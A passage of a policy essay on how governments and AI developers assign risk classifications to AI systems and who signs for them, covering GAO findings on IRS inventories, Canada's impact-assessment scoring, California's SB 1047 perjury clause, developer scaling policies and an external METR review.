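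Records of the safeguards are incomplete too. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. The agencies may still have put the safeguards in place, but an outsider has no way to check.

### Systems that nobody listed

An official can classify a system only if someone reports it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found several systems missing from the Internal Revenue Service's AI inventory, including tools that gather online information to build criminal cases and AI that the contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics. Both uses are close to purposes on OMB's list of those presumed to be high-impact.

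Officials left tools out of the AI inventory mostly through ignorance or confusion. IRS officials responsible for the ID.me contract did not know that the company used AI. Others knew about the inventory but not that it covered tools run by contractors. Criminal investigators said that OMB's 2024 instructions had been unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed sensitive information inside the agency. They planned to add seven tools to the inventory.

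GAO also found at least one problem with the information in 62 entries. The inventory listed 126 active uses, and over a quarter of them had no expected benefit recorded. The IRS had built a system to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had started using it to choose whom to audit for suspected non-compliance. All three uses shared one entry. GAO thought they should have separate entries, partly because each might need its own decision about whether it was high-impact, but the IRS disagreed.

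In 2024, the IRS began checking entries with the people who ran each system, but it suspended the checks in early 2025 after losing staff. A signature on each entry would not have replaced these checks, and could not have revealed tools that had no entry. Searching contracts for AI would have been more useful, and GAO found that the IRS had the software to do it.

Other agencies also had gaps. In a separate 2026 report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not published an inventory until March 2026. Its officials could not explain why, because staff had left and the records were poor. A rule that named one person and required any successor to formally take over the role might at least have left someone who could explain the delay.

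### Canada scores a questionnaire

Canadian federal departments classify systems that make or support administrative decisions by answering a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage a system scores determines its level, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Another 41 questions cover measures to reduce the risks. A department that scores at least 80% on those can deduct 15% from its risk score.

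Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which makes it Level III. If the department earns the deduction, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II.

Missing information can also lower the classification. Under the official instructions, a department chooses the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. If answers worth six points are unknown, the system in the example scores 84 points, just under 50%, and drops to Level II. This rewards people for not finding out, and it affects the classification before anyone approves it.

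The form records the name of the responsible Assistant Deputy Minister, a senior civil servant. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made that official, or someone the department's head named instead, responsible for "completing and releasing the final results" of the assessment. In the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), staff proposed that the official also be required to approve the assessment before publication. The October 2025 guide refers to a duty to approve assessments when departments review them.

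The 2024 proposals also included a report to the Secretariat, signed by the same official, confirming that the department complied with the directive. That signature would attest to compliance, not to the level assigned to the system. Approving the assessment comes closer to vouching for the level, because the answers determine it. But an official who approves 106 answers written by a team vouches for the level only indirectly, and may never ask which answers were close calls.

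Departments complete the questionnaire twice, once during design and again before the system goes into use. Qualified experts must also review some systems, and the type of review depends on the level. A system scored too low may therefore get a weaker review, which makes the mistake harder to find.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the scores are accurate. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because departments have to publish their final assessments. Independent teams could examine a random sample of the systems, answer the questions themselves, and compare their levels with the published ones. A good first step would be to count how often "unknown" answers had changed the level.

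### California's perjury clause

California came closest to requiring someone to attest to the risk classification itself. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models. Early versions let a developer avoid most of the bill's safety duties if it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone create a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The developer would have had to certify the basis for that conclusion "under penalty of perjury".

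The developer would have decided for itself that lighter duties applied, as with the exemption in the EU's AI Act, but California would have made a false certificate a crime.

Start-up founders and investors objected that nobody can predict everything a new model might do, and warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee its misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. The bill also protected developers who made a good-faith error, as long as they reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until they complied.

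I think Wiener was mostly right about the law, though the wording of the certificate would have mattered. Under California's penal code, an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true is treated the same as a statement the speaker knows to be false. Someone who certified without qualification that a model had no hazardous capability would therefore have taken a bigger risk than someone who certified what the tests had found.

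The critics may still have been right about how developers would behave. A cautious developer's lawyers might have advised it never to claim the exemption, even for a harmless model, because it could survive the cost of the duties but might not survive a criminal charge. The good-faith clause would have reduced this defensive classification only if signers trusted prosecutors to apply it generously.

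The legislature never tested this. Later amendments dropped the exemption but kept the perjury penalty for an annual certificate of compliance. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones. The final bill required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement about whether the company had followed the rules, but the signature no longer covered the model's category. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

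### Developers who classify their own models

Several leading AI companies have their own risk categories. Their safety policies define capability thresholds, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects.

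These executives decide the category, unlike the American official who signs to accept a system's risks. But the policies are voluntary and carry no legal penalty for a wrong decision. The executives also have an interest in launching the model.

However, they sometimes choose the higher rating. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. This may have been overclassification, but it was a reasonable way to handle a case that further testing had not settled.

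A more recent decision shows what an outside reviewer can add. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration in AI research due to AI. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

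Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Given the timing, the review may have contributed, but Anthropic could have been about to reach the conclusion anyway.

METR's criticism concerned how fast research was accelerating, so it does not prove that the August classification was wrong. But an accurate classification depends on accurate facts, and METR found a problem with those facts that the company's own process had missed or left in. Readers of the published version cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

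Company leaders signed for this decision only indirectly. US securities law requires the chief executive, the chief financial officer and a majority of the directors to sign a company's registration statement, and they can be liable for material errors in it. They signed the whole document and did not separately attest to the threshold decision. Even so, signing the statement to investors may carry more personal risk than making the decision under the safety policy did.

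### State laws and the bills in Congress

American legislators have not returned to the officer certification proposed in SB 1047's early drafts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties fall on the company, and no officer has to certify a model's risk category. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires companies to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

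The three main proposals in Congress in early December 2026 rely on a new regulator. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these central provisions depends on an executive's attestation.

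Illinois chose later verification through independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that SB 315 is the first state law to require these audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028. If auditors examine how a developer applied its own thresholds, they may be able to compare its ratings with the evidence its executives had when they decided.
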